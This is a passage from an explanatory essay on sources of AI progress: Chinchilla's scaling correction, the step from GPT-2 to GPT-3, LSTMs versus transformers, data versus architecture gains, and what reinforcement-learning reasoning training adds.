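| Ideal loss (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the network adds about 0.03 to the loss, but the extra text removes about 0.09. With this small net improvement, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4% instead of 13.6%, yet its MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher.

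Gopher's training matched the advice of the time. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Part of their mistake came from the training schedule. Developers usually make large adjustments to the weights at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took the loss partway through as an estimate of what a shorter run would achieve. A model halfway through its schedule has not had the small final adjustments, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ended there.

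The 2022 formula also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had trained on 20. The usual fitting procedure starts from 4,500 combinations of guesses, improves each one step by step and keeps the best (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the original fit had stopped improving its guesses too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version even worse.

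With the corrected constants (*E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366), the predicted losses are about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, half the gap that the published constants give. Under the published constants, even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done slightly worse than Chinchilla, but under the corrected ones, a network of about 2.2 trillion parameters, eight times Gopher's size, would have matched it. The corrected value of *B* is very uncertain, so the 2.2 trillion figure is only a rough guide.

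The recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter still held after the correction, but developers no longer treat it as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies now train smaller networks for much longer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that leading models exceed the Chinchilla ratio by up to 100 times.

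### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The best-known example of enlarging a network is the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Size was not the only difference, because GPT-3 also trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas GPT-2 learned mostly from a collection of about 9 billion.

The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much size alone contributed. If both models had trained on 300 billion tokens, the predicted loss would have been 2.26 for the smaller one and 2.01 for the larger. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 10% and 13% for the correct next token.

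The change in the models' abilities was more striking. OpenAI's first GPT model needed further training on labelled examples for each new task, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. It scored 43.9% on MMLU this way, compared with 25% for guessing and 34.5% for the average human rater.

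Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Of these, arithmetic best fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps.

Chinchilla raises another problem for claims about sudden abilities, because Wei and colleagues defined these abilities by model size and Chinchilla did better than a model four times its size. Du and colleagues avoid this by using loss instead, since a developer can reach a given loss with either more parameters or more text.

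*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a third view, from Lu and colleagues, that these abilities combine skills models already have, namely knowledge of language, memory and the use of examples in a prompt. This could explain why an ability looks new even if its components improved gradually. The question is unsettled, and it matters for safety because developers might not expect a dangerous ability if small models showed no sign of it.

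Building larger models later lost some of its appeal. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that compute was the main source of progress among the best models. The study compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

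Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the top model at the start of the period and the top model at the end. Industry-wide improvements in method were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This is weaker evidence for size than it seems, because compute rises with the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so Gopher and Chinchilla would have counted as equal despite their different sizes.

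### Recurrent networks and transformers

Until 2017 many language models were recurrent networks. The most successful type, the *LSTM*, reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. If it drops a name from the summary, it cannot go back and look the name up. A transformer instead uses *attention*, which lets it draw directly on any earlier token. Adding units to an LSTM or training it longer does not give it this mechanism, so the two architectures differ in kind.

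Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss as an estimate of the loss no model can remove. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. If the same trend continues, each further 10% cut in the remaining loss increases that ratio by about half.

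LSTMs therefore kept improving as they grew, but fell further behind transformers. By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed four improvements made to the transformer after 2017, including the newer way of marking each token's position, it needed more compute by roughly the same factor at every size.

A small experiment may make an excellent architecture look only slightly better than the old one, or even worse, if its advantage appears only at a larger size. Researchers who are looking for a better design but have little compute might therefore reject it.

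The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### Dividing up the gains

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute developers used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each gain's share of the total. For example, two successive tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each counts as half of it.

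| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |

By this count, a new architecture mattered far more than better use of an existing one. But the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. That version implied a more than 20,000-fold gain at about eight times the compute.

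Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of better training text, which other researchers consider the main source of progress. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he thought new architectures and training methods had recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested the idea by training models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

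The two studies disagree less than their totals suggest. Patel and Han's earliest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Both studies found only modest gains from later changes to the transformer. Architecture may therefore have mattered most when transformers replaced LSTMs, and better training text may have mattered most since then.

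Patel and Han's result also has limits. Their models were tiny by current standards, and small networks benefit more from careful selection because they have less room for useless material. The test questions were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice. Patel and Han add that work on recipes may have helped mainly by making larger networks trainable at all, since early designs often became unstable as they grew. An experiment on small models does not measure that benefit.

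Training the same architecture on better text is a difference in execution. Sometimes the training material comes from another model, as in *distillation*, where a small network learns to imitate the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an ability without showing that little was needed to create it.

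### What reasoning training adds

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, usually by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The architecture stays the same. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's main models came from better training of one network.

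The evidence that gains from reinforcement learning reflect better execution comes mostly from tests that give models many attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts.

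A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 50% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model is five times as likely to be right on a single attempt. But after 128 attempts at each problem, the base model has almost certainly solved both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the real results. Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest problems in one test, and found a correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved.

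Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that make a trained model better. Training had raised a small model's score on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised the score to 18.4%, reproducing 90.5% of the gain from training.

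Just making the base model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain. The trained model always started this way, and the word seems to lead into a more careful style of answer. Later replacements mattered more, and using the base model's own most likely token at the same points recovered much less of the gain. So the base model could already carry out most of the steps, but training taught it which step to take at a few important points. Because each replacement affects everything written after it, 4% of the tokens can account for a large part of the reasoning.

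Other experiments suggest that training can produce new skills. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented thousands of people so that a model could not have read about them. Some questions required the model to recall facts from training, some to use facts in the prompt, and some to combine the two. A model that learned the combined task directly from worked examples answered 90% of familiar types of question correctly, but only 18% of those involving kinds of relationship it had not practised. Models that first learned the two separate skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning did much better on the unfamiliar questions. Reinforcement learning helped much less if either skill was missing.

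*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions out of simpler tasks the model can already do. *h1* (2025) reports that models gained new abilities after training on short problems joined into longer ones.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in five attempts. Its accuracy on each step has improved only by degree, but it can now solve a problem that nobody would have seen it solve before.

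The strongest case for a new mechanism is the written reasoning itself. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, which limits how many operations it can do one after another. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read it and continue. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows mathematically that this allows a network of fixed depth to solve a much wider class of problems, including repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the one before. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early programming model whose success rate fell by a factor of two or three with each operation added to a chain.

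Before 2024, however, language models could already write out their steps when asked. Reasoning training taught them to do this for longer and with better judgement. Rewarding correct answers changed the design of the training, and researchers had to make it work, but most of what the finished network gains looks like better execution. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues are a reason to think that not all of the gain is execution. Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly small public models, and the longer training that companies now use might produce more that is new.

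### A good design in poor copies

In 2015 a reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. She doubted it, because the best AI of the day is the best that anyone has managed. With so many people working on AI, she thought it would be strange if a good design existed only in broken copies that were easy to fix.

Chinchilla shows that something like this did happen. At the start of 2022 the field had a good design, and most of the largest models were undertrained copies of it. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest, had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens, about a fortieth as much text per parameter as Chinchilla. Many people were working on these models, but that didn't prevent the fault because they were following similar advice.

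Grace's condition that the fault be easy to fix is harder to judge. Once Hoffmann and colleagues knew what was wrong, they corrected it by training a smaller network on more text, without a new architecture or more computation in the final run. But finding the fault took more than 400 training runs. A mechanic who knew that one of Grace's rocket cars had a broken fuel tank could repair it in an afternoon, but the developers of 2021 did not know that their models had a fault.

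The improvement was also modest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change increased efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale, far less than the difference between a rocket car that crawls and one that works. Chinchilla shows that Grace was wrong to think such a case would be strange, but it does not show that a weak AI is likely to be a badly made copy of a brilliant one.

Later evidence is more favourable to the reader. If SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-4o, better training turned one base model, at roughly the level Yudkowsky compared to the village idiot, into several generations of much stronger systems in a year and a half. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company, after allowing for compute and release date. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects different purposes,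 since a company may train one model for general knowledge and another for programming, but the gap also suggests that even experienced developers do not get the most out of every model.

### Faults without mutations

We can learn less about people from these comparisons than the shared vocabulary suggests. People carry different harmful mutations, so geneticists can compare those with a particular fault to those without it. Artificial networks have no mutational load, and their faults come mainly from their developers' decisions. When most developers made the same mistake, it was hard to detect by comparing their models, so someone had to train a model without it.

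Chance plays a small part. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same training procedure can end with slightly different scores, and Patel and Han trained several copies of most of their models for this reason. These differences are a little like the chance differences in how two brains grow, but a developer can repeat the run as often as the budget allows and keep the best result.

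The developer can then run thousands of exact copies of that result. None of the copies is weaker than the others, so there is no weaker one to compare with the best, and all of them share any fault in the original.
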